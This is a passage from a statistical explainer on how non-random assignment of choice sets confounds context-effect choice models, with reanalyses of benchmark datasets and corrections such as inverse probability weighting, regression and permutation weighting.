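| Mostly cat people, in the reverse proportions | 51.6% | 48.4% |

With the original assignment, the context model predicts better than the constant share, and more test data would only confirm this. When a coin toss decides the assignment, the context model does worse than the constant share. When the assignment is reversed, it does worse than a model that gives cats and dogs 50% each.

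Whether this matters depends on how the shop uses the model. The context model is the better choice for forecasting sales under the shop's present policy, because a fish on the page indicates a customer who likes dogs. But if the shop started showing everyone a fish in order to sell more dogs, sales would not rise.

A new assignment process can expose the error because it breaks the link between customers and the pages they see. A drop in accuracy would not by itself prove confounding, since tastes might also have changed. A more direct check is to assign the two sets at random to the same population and compare the dog's share in each. The context model predicts a difference of 20 percentage points, while a model with fixed preferences predicts none.

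Researchers can run similar checks in simulations, where they know the true preferences. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, call a recommender model resistant to exposure bias if changing which items users see does not change the rankings it learns from unlimited data. They focus on items that appear too often or beside unusually strong or weak rivals, rather than on sets matched to people's tastes, but their criterion applies here too. The constant-share model would rank dogs first under any of the three assignments in the table. The context model's rankings change with the assignment. It ties cats and dogs in sets without fish when trained on the original data, but in sets with fish when trained on the reversed data.

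Some websites may already have suitable data. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that recommenders and chatbots usually select content partly at random. They study how features of the content affect users, which raises the same problem. People who ask a chatbot about homework may get more facts in their answers and also use it more, so facts can seem to increase use even if they don't. The paper's solution is to record, for each user, an alternative the system could have shown and how likely it was relative to what the user saw. Among users with the same odds, which of the two options each user saw was due only to chance.

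The pet shop could do this if its software recorded each customer's probability of seeing a fish. Among the 240 customers with a 75% chance of seeing a fish, the dog's share is 75% whether or not they saw one. Among the 80 with a 25% chance, the dog's share is 25% either way. The apparent effect of the fish disappears, and the shop doesn't need to know what distinguishes the two groups. This would not work if the software always showed a fish to dog people and never to cat people, because neither group would include both customers who saw a fish and customers who didn't.

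## What the standard datasets show once assignment is considered

The pet shop could clear up the confusion because its software had each customer's probability of seeing a fish. The datasets researchers use to test context models rarely include such probabilities, but for most of them we can find out roughly who saw which options and why.

### San Francisco: lists that analysts deduced

The CDM's first evidence from everyday choices came from the two San Francisco travel surveys, which researchers still use to benchmark newer models. The work trips date from 1990, according to the abstract of *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling* (Koppelman and Bhat, 2006), a training manual for the US Federal Transit Administration.

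According to Tomlinson and colleagues, analysts deduced each traveller's options from their survey answers, and the travellers never saw a list. The analysts included walking if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had at least one car.

The work trips contain a clear violation of regularity. One group of 1,661 commuters could drive alone, share a car with one other person, share with two or more, or take public transport, and 72% of them drove alone. Another 829 commuters had the same options plus a bicycle, and 83% of them drove alone. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is $6.5 \times 10^{-9}$ by Fisher's exact test.

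Either the option of cycling makes driving more attractive, or the two groups differ in other ways that affect how they commute. Both lists include driving and neither includes walking, so under the analysts' rules everyone in the comparison had a car and a licence and lived at least four miles from work. Under those rules, the groups differ only in whatever put a bicycle on the list. If that was a second, longer distance limit, the 1,661 commuters without a bicycle on their list had the longest commutes, and they may have had more reason to take a train or share the cost of petrol. Tastes and lists need not be strongly linked to produce the difference between the groups. About 37% of the solo drivers had a bicycle on their list, against 23% of the other commuters.

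Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar violation in the shopping trips, for people who drove alone one way and shared a car the other. The evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.005). A survey with many different lists allows many such comparisons, and one could easily reach that p-value by chance.

#### Adding facts about the travellers

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested whether context still mattered once the model included information about each traveller. They compared a logit, a CDM, a multinomial logit with chooser covariates, and a CDM with the same covariates. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood from each addition.

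| Addition | Work trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|
| Context, without covariates | 85 | 96 |
| Context, with covariates | 20 (p = 0.08) | 29 (p = 0.36) |
| Covariates, without context | 883 | 343 |
| Covariates, with context | 819 | 276 |

Including covariates in the model reduces the gain from context by about three quarters for work trips and 70% for shopping trips, while including context reduces the gain from covariates much less. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that choice set confounding is a more likely explanation of the survey results than context effects. The p-values not shown are all below $10^{-10}$.

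Even without covariates, the gain from context is small. On 5,029 work trips, 85 units raise the typical probability of the actual choice by less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues' results imply a 14% rise for the same survey, so the two teams probably prepared the data or fitted the logit differently.

The p-value of 0.08 depends on how one counts parameters. A log-likelihood gain of 20 gives a test statistic of about 40. The CDM's pulls already include the baseline utilities of the multinomial logit, so with six modes the context terms should add 24 free parameters. With 24 degrees of freedom, that statistic has a p-value of about 0.02, while 0.08 corresponds to about 29 degrees of freedom. For shopping trips, the same count lowers the p-value from 0.36 to about 0.15. A small context effect on work trips may therefore remain, but it cannot add much to the fit, since 24 useless parameters would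 produce an average gain of about 12.

#### Could the test have found a real effect?

To separate the effects of context from those of covariates, an analyst needs people who have the same covariates but different choice sets, and the rules for assigning choice sets in these surveys leave few such people.

In an extreme hypothetical case, all car owners, and only car owners, have driving in their choice set. Commuters without a car split evenly between bus and bicycle, while owners who leave the car at home prefer the bus three to one. In this example, the difference is entirely a context effect, because having the car as an option makes cycling seem like hard work. The CDM fits these choices exactly, but so does a multinomial logit that includes car ownership, and adding context terms to that logit doesn't improve the fit. The tests would show the San Francisco pattern in its most extreme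 form, even though context caused the whole difference.

The four-mile rule has a different weakness, which is that the limit exists only in the analysts' files. Commuters who live 3.9 and 4.1 miles from work have different lists, but both can walk if they want to. Comparing them therefore could not reveal an effect of being able to walk, even though their circumstances are almost the same.

The non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that context effects are absent. The large gains from covariates are more informative because they show that facts about the travellers strongly predict their choices. Those facts also determined the travellers' lists, so both conditions for a fair comparison between lists fail. The surveys cannot support the claim that commuters' preferences depend on context, although some commuters' preferences may.

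### Cars matched to buying plans

The survey of alternative-fuel cars contains 4,654 choices, each from six hypothetical vehicles. Tomlinson and Benson fitted the LCL with features measured in standard deviations and examined its largest context effects. Three were self-effects, in which a higher share of one body type in the choice set raises the weight on that body type. To check each effect separately, they refitted the model with every other context effect set to zero.

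| Body type | Basic weight | Self-effect, full model | Self-effect, alone | Test statistic, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | −0.49 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 239 |
| Van | −0.13 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 309 |
| Station wagon | −0.23 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 153 |

A statistic above 10.8 is significant at the 0.001 level, so the evidence for these effects is very strong. Trucks have the lowest basic weight of any body type. If the share of trucks in the choice set is one standard deviation above average, their weight rises to 0.57, close to the 0.60 for SUVs.

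People who dislike trucks would be unlikely to start liking them after seeing several at once. The effects were so large that Tomlinson and Benson looked up the original description of the survey, which David Brownstone and colleagues had published in 1996. The designers had shown each household vehicles with body types and prices "similar (but not identical)" to those of the vehicle it planned to buy next, so people who saw many trucks had already said they wanted one. McFadden and Kenneth Train's influential 2000 article used the same data without mentioning how the vehicles were chosen.

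The matching also explains why the LCL predicted held-out choices better than the conditional logit, since the held-out households had received matched vehicles too.

Tomlinson and Benson suggest using the LCL to look for targeting in other datasets, with many positive self-effects as the warning sign. An attraction effect would also be positive, so this pattern does not establish targeting. Large coefficients can also be meaningless. In the car data, the model estimated that SUVs raise the weight on station wagons by 0.89, but this effect on its own did not improve the fit at all. These data also do not determine all of the LCL's parameters, so some of the estimates depend on the fitting procedure's penalty on large values.

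### Expedia's hotels

On Expedia, the choice set is the page of search results, which depends on the destination and dates the guest entered and on the site's own selection. Guests can also filter results by features such as star rating, and Tomlinson and Benson could not tell whether the data include filtered searches.

Four of the five largest context effects in the LCL change the weight on price. That weight is normally negative, so a positive effect means guests mind a high price less.

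| Higher average on the page | Weight affected | Effect, full model | Effect, alone | p-value, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location score | price | −0.47 | −0.13 | 0.002 |
| Share of hotels on promotion | price | 0.27 | 0.13 | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Review score | price | −0.19 | −0.13 | $8.6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Star rating | price | 0.15 | 0.20 | $6.0 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Price | star rating | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.046 |

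Some of these effects have a plausible psychological explanation. For example, a page full of discounts might make guests feel better about booking an expensive room. But star ratings and review scores have opposite effects, even though both measure quality. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that people who search for five-star hotels are not looking for the cheapest option, while people who search for well-reviewed hotels want a good deal. In this explanation, guests with different preferences see different pages, and the pages don't change anyone's preferences.

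The five effects in the table also account for little of the model's success. Their statistics, each from a separate test, sum to about 125, while the LCL with all 25 context effects has a statistic of 3,712. In the car survey, the statistics for the three self-effects sum to 701, compared with 1,320 for the whole model. Such statistics are not strictly additive, but the contrast suggests that the Expedia result has no simple explanation based on price.

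#### Why covariates do not settle it

Tomlinson and colleagues repeated their test with covariates on the Expedia data and found the opposite of the San Francisco result. Context improved the log-likelihood by 2,345 without covariates and by 2,294 with them, only 2% less.

Weighting the data to imitate random pages reduces the price effects but does not eliminate them. The remaining effects could be real, but Tomlinson and colleagues consider it very likely that the covariates are inadequate, whether or not there are also true context effects. The covariates describe the search, such as the number of adults and children and the length of the stay. Two couples who each want three nights in Rome can have very different ideas of a good hotel. If the website or the guests' own filters responded to those ideas, the choice of hotels on the page would still reveal something about taste that the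 covariates miss.

Another problem is that Tomlinson and Benson, like Zhang and colleagues, kept only searches that ended in a booking. If half of all visitors will pay for luxury and the site shows pages at random, the other half will still leave a page of expensive five-star hotels without booking. Everyone who remains in the data for that page is willing to pay, so high star ratings appear to make guests less sensitive to price. Randomizing the pages would not remove this distortion unless the data also included the people who left.

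### Sushi drawn at random

In the sushi survey, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from a list of 100. Tomlinson and Benson treated the top-ranked kind as the choice. Since the draw did not depend on the respondent, choice set confounding cannot explain the results.

The clearest effect was that people liked oiliness less when the ten kinds were oilier on average. Its coefficient was −0.20 in the full model and −0.26 when estimated alone, and its p-value of $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ remains very small even after allowing for the 36 context effects tested. When estimated alone, the other four of the five largest effects were not significant, and each shrank by at least half.

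Unlike the self-effects for trucks, this one is negative. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that it is causal and might be an example of the similarity effect. Even if it is, individual tastes may not change. Suppose half of all diners choose only oily sushi and the other half only lean. With eight oily kinds and two lean ones, each oily kind gets about 6% of the choices and each lean kind gets 25%. With two oily kinds and eight lean ones, the figures are reversed. A model with the same weights for everyone would show that an oily menu makes people like oily sushi less, when in fact the same half of diners is spread over more oily kinds.

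The data give some support to this interpretation. The LCL fitted significantly better than a conditional logit, which assumes that everyone has the same tastes. When Tomlinson and Benson compared the DLCL with a mixed logit, both of which allow for different types of people, the difference in fit was not significant at their threshold of 0.001 (p = 0.009).

Context did not improve predictions of held-out sushi choices (p = 0.31). This is consistent with the oiliness effect, which is small in practice. The average of ten random kinds of sushi varies by only about 0.3 standard deviations from one set to the next. That changes the weight on oiliness by about 0.08, too little to alter many predictions.

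The one dataset here with random choice sets has a detectable context effect, but modeling it doesn't measurably improve prediction. The gains are significant for the car survey and Expedia, where the sets are matched or selected. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and random sets also vary less than targeted ones, so a context model has less variation to learn from.

### Pairs of districts and shoes

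The comparisons of electoral districts come from two studies, one in which 298 people judged 12 pairs each and another in which 90 people judged 20 pairs each. Bower and Balzano assume in their theory that each pair is drawn at random from all possible pairs, but they do not say how the surveys assigned pairs to respondents. The respondents in each study cannot all have seen the same pairs, because that would give at most 32 different pairs and the training data contain 94.

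Targeting is nevertheless unlikely, because to match pairs to tastes, the researchers would have had to know in advance how each respondent judges compactness. A more realistic concern is that respondents in the two studies may have judged compactness differently. The studies had no districts in common, so a model fitted to both would treat this as a difference between the districts. This could not explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity, because the three districts in each violation must come from the same study. Those violations could still come from differences between people within a study, or from chance.

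In the shoe data, where five people judged each pair, the salient feature model did no better than the conditional logit, so there is no apparent context effect for the assignment to explain.

### Choice sets that people make themselves

In some datasets, the choosers assembled their own options. YOOCHOOSE records sessions in an online shop, and Tomlinson and colleagues treat the items a customer clicked on as the choice set for a purchase. A customer who wants running shoes clicks on running shoes, so taste determines the choice set before the purchase. Tomlinson and colleagues doubt that basic covariates such as age or gender could explain how people browse.

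The thirteen social networks have a similar problem. A user's options are the contacts of an existing contact, so they depend on the contacts the user made earlier. On the forum MathOverflow and in Facebook wall posts, for example, shared contacts matter more when the people in the choice set are popular. This could be a context effect, or users with popular contacts could differ from other users.

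The choice sets are also partly guesswork. The data show that a user contacted someone new, but not which mutual contact led to it. When there were several candidates, Tomlinson and Benson picked one at random and used that person's contacts as the choice set. The LCL's significant improvement on all thirteen networks is good evidence that the make-up of these sets helps to predict new links, but much weaker evidence about why it helps.

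### Benchmarks since 2021

Researchers still use mostly the same benchmarks despite the warning about confounding. In 2023, Wang, Li and Talluri tested their attention network on San Francisco, Expedia and sushi data, among others. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the San Francisco and Expedia data again and added two more datasets.

One of the added datasets covers trips in London, where every traveller has the same four options. The list of options therefore carries no information about the traveller, but features such as travel times and fares might, because they depend on where people live, and someone who hates driving may have chosen to live near a station. The data also include each traveller's age, driving licence status and number of cars, so the networks have less need to infer these facts from the options. DeepHalo beat the best network without context effects by about two percentage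 points.

The other added dataset contains bookings from one hotel and includes leaving without booking as an option, which avoids the problem of missing visitors in the Expedia data. If the rooms on offer changed with the season or with how early people booked, business travellers and tourists may have seen different sets. Zhang and colleagues had data on five hotels and chose this one because its context effects were more pronounced, so DeepHalo's gain here is probably larger than it would be at a typical hotel.

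Assignment also affects what we can learn from a network's interactions. On the San Francisco shopping trips, DeepHalo fitted as well when limited to second-order effects as it did without a limit. Zhang and colleagues infer that low-order interactions can capture human choice behaviour. But the same result would appear if a few simple rules about cars and distances had produced the choice sets, and such rules did produce at least part of them.

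### What is left of the reported effects

| Dataset | How people got their options | Reported effect | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco trips | analysts deduced them from distance, licence and car ownership | violations of regularity, better fit with context | at most a small effect on work trips |
| Alternative-fuel cars | designers matched them to buying plans | strong positive self-effects | no evidence of changed preferences |
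| Expedia | the website and the guest's search | several effects on the weight of price | better prediction on the same site, cause unclear |
| Sushi | random draw | less liking for oiliness in oily sets | an effect on the group's choices, perhaps not on individual tastes |
| Districts | researchers chose the pairs, rule for dividing them not stated | better prediction of rankings, intransitive choices | both, though differences between people may explain the second |
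| Social networks | users' earlier contacts, partly guessed | better fit on all thirteen | better prediction, cause unclear |
| London trips | same four modes for everyone | small gain for context networks | the gain, though features may reveal tastes |

The concern affects the CDM most. Its main evidence from everyday choices came from San Francisco, and its basic form uses no information about people except which options they had. The LCL is equally vulnerable on Expedia and the car survey, but it shows one effect in the sushi data that targeting cannot explain. The neural networks can use any information about taste that a choice set carries, and most of their reported gains come from data in which choice sets are likely to carry it. Comparisons with the mixed logit are also less fair than they seem, because the mixed logit's fixed shares prevent it from using the choice set to infer the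 chooser's type.

The salient feature model is the least affected by choice set assignment. Its best results come from pairs that researchers selected, and it was tested on other people's rankings of districts that were not in its training data, which is harder than predicting more choices from the same source. The data, not the formula, makes the model less affected, since the formula would fit the letting site's misleading records just as well.

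## Correcting for assignment with data about the choosers

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two corrections from medical statistics to choice data, with the choice set as the treatment. One reweights the recorded choices so that the sets look randomly assigned, which requires covariates of the choosers that explain which sets they were given. The other adds chooser covariates to the preference model, and these must explain the choosers' preferences.

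### Weighting each choice by its choice set

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) weights each recorded choice by one over the probability that the chooser was given that choice set. A choice from a set that such a person rarely sees gets a large weight, because it must also represent similar people who saw other sets.

In the pet example, cat people see a fish a quarter of the time and dog people three quarters of the time. A cat person who saw a fish therefore gets a weight of 4, and one who did not gets a weight of 4/3.

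| | Choices | Weight | Weighted choices | Weighted choices of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat people, no fish | 60 | 4/3 | 80 | 20 |
| Dog people, no fish | 60 | 4 | 240 | 180 |
| Cat people, fish | 20 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| Dog people, fish | 180 | 4/3 | 240 | 180 |

After weighting, each set has 80 cat people and 240 dog people, the same mix as the population. The dog's share is 200 out of 320, or 5/8, with or without a fish, so the apparent attraction effect is gone.

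To fit a choice model to weighted data, the analyst maximises

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{(a, C, i)} \frac{\log P_\theta(i \mid C)}{N \Pr(C \mid x_a)},$$

where the sum runs over the recorded choices, $x_a$ contains the covariates of chooser $a$, and $N$ is the number of different choice sets in the data. If the covariates fully explain assignment, $\Pr(C \mid x_a)$ equals $\Pr(C \mid a)$. Among $n$ records, the expected weighted number of choices of $i$ from $C$ is then

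$$\frac{n}{N}\sum_a \Pr(a)\, \frac{\Pr(C \mid a)}{\Pr(C \mid x_a)}\, \Pr(i \mid a, C) = \frac{n}{N}\sum_a \Pr(a) \Pr(i \mid a, C) .$$

This is what the analyst would expect from $n$ choices if everyone had received a set at random. The weighting preserves real context effects, because $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$ can still depend on $C$. If a fish really made dogs more attractive, the weighted shares would still differ between choice sets.

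#### Covariates that explain the assignment

IPW assumes what Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set ignorability, which means that among people with the same covariates, the choice set is unrelated to who the person is, or $\Pr(C \mid a, x_a) = \Pr(C \mid x_a)$. The data cannot confirm this, so the analyst has to know how the sets came about. The assumption is most plausible when a recommender system chose the sets and the analyst has every covariate the system used. It is much less plausible when people assembled their own sets by browsing an online shop.

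Covariates that are only roughly accurate may correct very little. Suppose a survey correctly labels 80% of cat people and 80% of dog people in the pet data. Weighting by these labels gives the dog a share of 54.5% without a fish and 68.7% with one. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 14, but the weighted data still violate regularity.

Even companies that run recommenders can lose the covariates they need. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), from the advertising company Criteo, points out that everything that determined a past recommendation is known in principle, but engineers routinely leave some of it out. The paper simulates a team that personalises recommendations with two user features, then drops one to save effort and trains a simpler model on the previous day's clicks. The old system used the dropped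 feature to decide who saw what, so the feature confounds those clicks and the new model's click rate falls. The rate recovers a day later, when the model trains on clicks from its own recommendations. But if the team compares the two systems in an A/B test and trains both on a shared log, the simpler one performs worse for as long as the test runs. Separate logs avoid the problem but give each model less data. The simulations concern single recommendations, but the same mistake with choice sets would violate choice set ignorability.

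#### Every set must be possible for everyone

IPW also needs positivity, which means that every chooser has some chance of receiving every choice set in the analysis. If cat people never saw a fish, there would be no choices by cat people from sets with a fish to weight up. The San Francisco surveys violate positivity because the analysts never listed driving for people without a car. Weighting therefore can't show how people like Ana would choose if they could drive.

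Probabilities close to zero are also a problem because they give a few observations extreme weights, which can give IPW estimates a high variance (*Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies*, 2026). If cat people saw a fish only 1% of the time, one cat person who did would count as much as a hundred people. Even the moderate weights in the pet example reduce precision. Although 120 people faced the set without a fish, the weighted share for that set is only as precise as an unweighted share from 96 people.

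A strong enough model of preferences can partly replace positivity. *Learning an Optimal Assortment Policy under Observational Data* (Han, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who wants to find the most profitable set of products from past sales. If customers follow a logit, each product in the best set has to appear often enough in the data, but the set itself need not appear at all. This is possible because the logit satisfies IIA. Without IIA, even unlimited data on the sets a seller offered may not be enough to work out the revenue from a set it never offered, as *PASTA* (2025) shows in an example with two products and two types of customer. A test for context effects cannot assume IIA, so it depends more on the relevant sets appearing in the data.

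### Putting the covariates into the utility

The second correction is regression, which adds the covariates to the utilities, as the multinomial logit does. It assumes preference ignorability, which means that people with the same covariates have the same probabilities of choosing each item from the same choice set, so $\Pr(i \mid a, x_a, C) = \Pr(i \mid x_a, C)$. It also assumes that the model's formula is correct. If both assumptions hold, then with enough data the fitted model recovers each person's choice probabilities, whereas IPW recovers only the population's. The choice sets can be assigned in any way that lets the data identify the model's parameters.

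An insurance broker illustrates the difference between the two kinds of ignorability. Suppose the broker chooses which plans to show a household based only on its income, while the household's choice also depends on its health. An analyst who knows everyone's income can use IPW, because income explains the assignment. But regression is not guaranteed to work for individual households, because income does not fully explain their preferences. If the analyst instead knows everything that matters to the household, but the broker also relied on impressions from a phone call, regression would work and IPW might not.

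Regression is still useful in the first case because, among households with the same income, the plans on offer are unrelated to health. A flexible enough model would therefore get the average choices at each income right. But those averages combine healthy and sick households, and the average choices of people with different fixed preferences can violate IIA. A logit with income as a covariate would then fit imperfectly, and adding context terms could improve the fit even though no household's preferences depend on context.

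Economists have long included covariates in choice models to learn how age or income affects decisions. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that this practice may have reduced choice set confounding by accident, which would help explain why few people noticed the problem. Their San Francisco result is an example of this correction, since most of the gain from context disappeared once the model included facts about the travellers.

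### Using both corrections

An analyst who is unsure which assumption holds can fit a model with covariates to weighted data, a combination statisticians call doubly robust. The analyst keeps IPW's guarantee for the population if the covariates explain the assignment and the set probabilities are right, and regression's guarantee for individuals if the covariates explain preferences and the choice model is right. The analyst has neither guarantee if both sets of conditions fail.

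Adding weights to a correct regression increases the variance of its estimates. For example, the 240 dog people choose a dog three quarters of the time, whether or not the choice set includes a fish, so a correct regression can pool all 240 choices to estimate that share. With the weights, the pooled estimate is only as precise as an unweighted one from 180 people. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore advise using only one correction when there is good reason to trust its assumption.

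### A test on simulated choices

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the corrections on simulated data, where they could also generate choices from random sets. The 20 items and the choosers each had a position on a circle, and choosers preferred items close to their own position. The simulation also included real context effects of the kind in the CDM, with pulls between −1 and 1 that were the same for every chooser.

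A quarter of the time, the chooser received a completely random set. Otherwise, item $i$ entered the set of chooser $a$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\, x_a^\top y_i}},$$

where $x_a$ and $y_i$ are the two positions and $c$ is the strength of the confounding. When $c$ is 0, every item has a 50% chance. When $c$ is 2, an item at the chooser's own position has an 88% chance and one on the opposite side has a 12% chance.

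Each of the 16 trials had 10,000 choices. Tomlinson and colleagues gave the models the choosers' positions but not the items'. They trained the models on confounded data, then tested them on further confounded data and on choices from uniformly random sets. They scored each model by how high it ranked the option the chooser picked.

As the confounding grew stronger, the logit, multinomial logit and CDM without weights all predicted better on the confounded test data and worse on the random sets. Someone who tested only on confounded data, as is usual, would have thought the models were improving.

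| Model | Includes tastes | Includes context effects | Effect of IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | no | no | better predictions on random sets |
| Multinomial logit | yes | no | better predictions on random sets |
| CDM | no | yes | removes the false improvement on confounded data, slightly worse when confounding is weak |
| CDM with covariates | yes | yes | unnecessary |

The CDM with covariates has the same form as the process that generated the choices, so it predicted well on random sets without any weights. The multinomial logit had the same covariates, which fully described people's tastes, but its predictions still got worse because it left out context effects. Correcting for assignment with regression therefore requires the right model as well as the right covariates.

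The weights worked even though the model used to estimate them was slightly wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated each item's chance of entering a set separately and multiplied the results, which treats the items as independent given the chooser's position. That is not quite true when a quarter of the sets come from a different process. In other respects the experiment was favourable to both corrections, since the covariates contained everything that affected either the sets or the tastes. The corrections can therefore work when their assumptions hold, but few real datasets have such complete covariates.

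### Expedia after weighting

The Expedia data come closer to meeting the assumptions of IPW than those of regression. The covariates describe the search, so they are more likely to explain which hotels appeared than which one a guest would like.

To apply IPW, Tomlinson and colleagues needed the probability of each page of hotels. They could not estimate this for whole pages, so they modelled only the average of each of five features: price, star rating, review score, location score and whether the hotel was on promotion. They assumed that these averages follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution whose centre depends on the search:

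$$\bar y_C \sim \mathcal{N}(W x_a + z,\ \Sigma) .$$

The model is easy to fit. An ordinary least-squares regression of the averages on the covariates gives $W$ and $z$, and the covariance of the residuals gives $\Sigma$. A booking's weight is inversely proportional to the density at its page's averages, so bookings by guests who saw an unusual page for their kind of search get more weight.

Weighting made the aversion to high prices much weaker in all four models that Tomlinson and colleagues fitted, which were the conditional logit and the LCL, each with and without covariates. They attribute this to how Expedia selects the hotels it shows. If the hotels already match the location and quality that guests want, guests can take the cheapest, and price seems to matter more than anything else. On a random page, many cheap hotels would be unsuitable for other reasons, so location and star rating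 would matter more. The effects of the page's average features on the weight of price also shrank in both versions of the LCL, but did not vanish.

The direction of these changes fits the explanation, but their size depends on a rough approximation. Normal densities fall off quickly away from the mean. If the five averages varied independently, a page two standard deviations from its expected value on every feature would get about 22,000 times the weight of a page that matched its expected values exactly. A few unusual pages could therefore strongly influence the estimates.

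The weighted data also differ from data on random pages. Dividing by the density makes all combinations of averages within the range of the data about equally common. By contrast, if Expedia drew 25 hotels at random for each page, most pages would have averages close to the overall mean.

#### Does the better fit mean more rational guests?

Weighting also greatly increased the log-likelihood. Tomlinson and colleagues rescaled the weighted values to make them comparable in size with the original ones, and interpret them as estimates of how well the models would fit choices from random pages.

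| Model | Original data | Weighted data | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional logit | −839,499 | −786,653 | 52,846 |
| Conditional logit with covariates | −838,281 | −785,753 | 52,528 |
| LCL | −837,154 | −784,770 | 52,384 |
| LCL with covariates | −835,986 | −783,928 | 52,058 |

The rise is more than twenty times the gain from adding context to the conditional logit. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that accounting for confounding makes the choices much more consistent with random utility maximisation.

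That conclusion does not follow, because the two columns describe different collections of pages, and choices are easier to predict on some pages than on others. A guest who books at random contributes −3.40 to the log-likelihood on a page of 30 hotels and −3.22 on a page of 25. If the data contain the 276,593 choices that Tomlinson and Benson used, the total rise in log-likelihood is 0.19 per choice. Replacing pages of 30 hotels with pages of 25 would produce almost all of that rise, even if every guest booked at random.

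The weights may well have favoured short pages. The average price of five hotels varies more than the average price of thirty, so short pages tend to lie further from their expected averages and receive larger weights. Weighting could also favour pages where one hotel clearly stands out. The rise is nearly the same for all four models, as one would expect if the weighted pages were simply easier to predict.

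Comparing models within each column is more informative because the comparison then uses the same pages. Adding context improves the conditional logit by 2,345 units in the original data and 1,883 in the weighted data. With covariates in both models, the gain falls from about 2,295 to 1,825. Weighting therefore removes about a fifth of the gain from context. On this measure, the choices are somewhat more consistent with fixed preferences after weighting, but most of the apparent context effect remains.

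#### A possible check

Tomlinson and colleagues had no choices from deliberately randomised pages to test their weighted models on, but the Expedia data may allow a partial check. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) explains that the site listed the matching hotels in random order for about 30% of searches. The data contain only the first page of results, so when more hotels matched than the page could hold, those shown should be a random selection of the matches. An analyst could fit the LCL to these searches alone and see whether the price effects resemble the weighted estimates.

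The check would have its own problems. Greminger's sample has 51,510 searches in random order, but only about 8% ended in a booking, which leaves about 4,100 choices. Guests still chose the destination and dates themselves. It is also unclear whether these searches are comparable to those with Expedia's own ranking. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses a sample in which the booking rate was apparently 93% with Expedia's ranking and 13% with random order. The gap is so large that the two kinds of search were probably included in the data under different criteria. *Sequential Search Models* (2021) reports that people in the random group booked further ahead on average, which raises doubts about whether Expedia assigned guests to the groups at random.

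### Too many possible choice sets

In a medical study with one drug, the analyst only has to estimate the probability that each patient receives it. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Ma and Li, 2023) describes a similarly simple treatment in research on ratings, where a user either was or wasn't exposed to a particular film or product. But a choice set is a combination of items, and 20 items form more than a million sets of two or more. The 10,000 choices in the simulation could cover at most 1% of these sets, so an analyst couldn't estimate each set's probability by counting how often it occurred.

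The analyst therefore has to assume some structure, and small errors can compound. If the analyst multiplies 20 separate item probabilities, as in the simulation, and each is 10% too low, the probability of the set is 88% too low and its weight is about eight times too large. Modelling the averages avoids this multiplication but discards information. A page of similar mid-priced hotels and a page that mixes cheap and luxury ones can have the same average price, and the Gaussian model would then give both the same probability for the same guest.

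Researchers who evaluate recommender systems face the same problem when they use old logs to predict how a new system would perform. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) notes that methods for whole lists of items need extra assumptions to make the number of combinations manageable. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024), weights for complete lists have high variance, which can also affect doubly robust estimators. Its method learns a simpler description of each list and computes weights for the descriptions. A survey, *Causal Inference with Complex Treatments* (2024), describes a related method that compresses each bundle of treatments into a few numbers and then chooses weights that make these numbers unrelated to the confounders. The average features of a hotel page are also a simple description,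 but Tomlinson and colleagues chose them in advance instead of learning them from data. A learned description might keep information that the averages lose, such as how much the hotels differ.

Another approach avoids estimating the set probabilities. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) makes a second copy of the data and shuffles the treatments among the people, so that treatments and covariates are unrelated in the copy. It then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of person and treatment from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair a probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, its weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$.

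In the pet example, shuffling the choice sets among the 320 people gives these numbers on average:

| | Real data | Shuffled data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat people, no fish | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Dog people, no fish | 60 | 90 | 1.50 |
| Cat people, fish | 20 | 50 | 2.50 |
| Dog people, fish | 180 | 150 | 0.83 |

The dog's weighted share is again 5/8 in both sets. These weights equal $\Pr(C)/\Pr(C \mid x_a)$. This version of IPW, called stabilised weighting, keeps each choice set as common as it was before weighting. Using these weights on the Expedia data would make the original and weighted log-likelihoods easier to compare, because the overall mix of pages would stay about the same.

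The method replaces a model of a million probabilities with a yes-or-no question that any standard classifier can answer, and the analyst can check the classifier's performance on held-out data. Arbour and colleagues tested it on treatments with two values and on continuous doses, so we don't know how well it works on choice sets. For hotel searches, an analyst would have to shuffle pages only among searches for the same destination and similar dates, because a guest looking for a room in Rome could never have received a page of hotels in Oslo.

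### When the records leave out people's tastes

Better estimates of the set probabilities do not help if the assignment depends on something the analyst never recorded. Wang avoids needing covariates by calculating bounds on the population's choices. Other researchers have looked for substitutes for the missing covariates, and a person's earlier choices are an obvious candidate.

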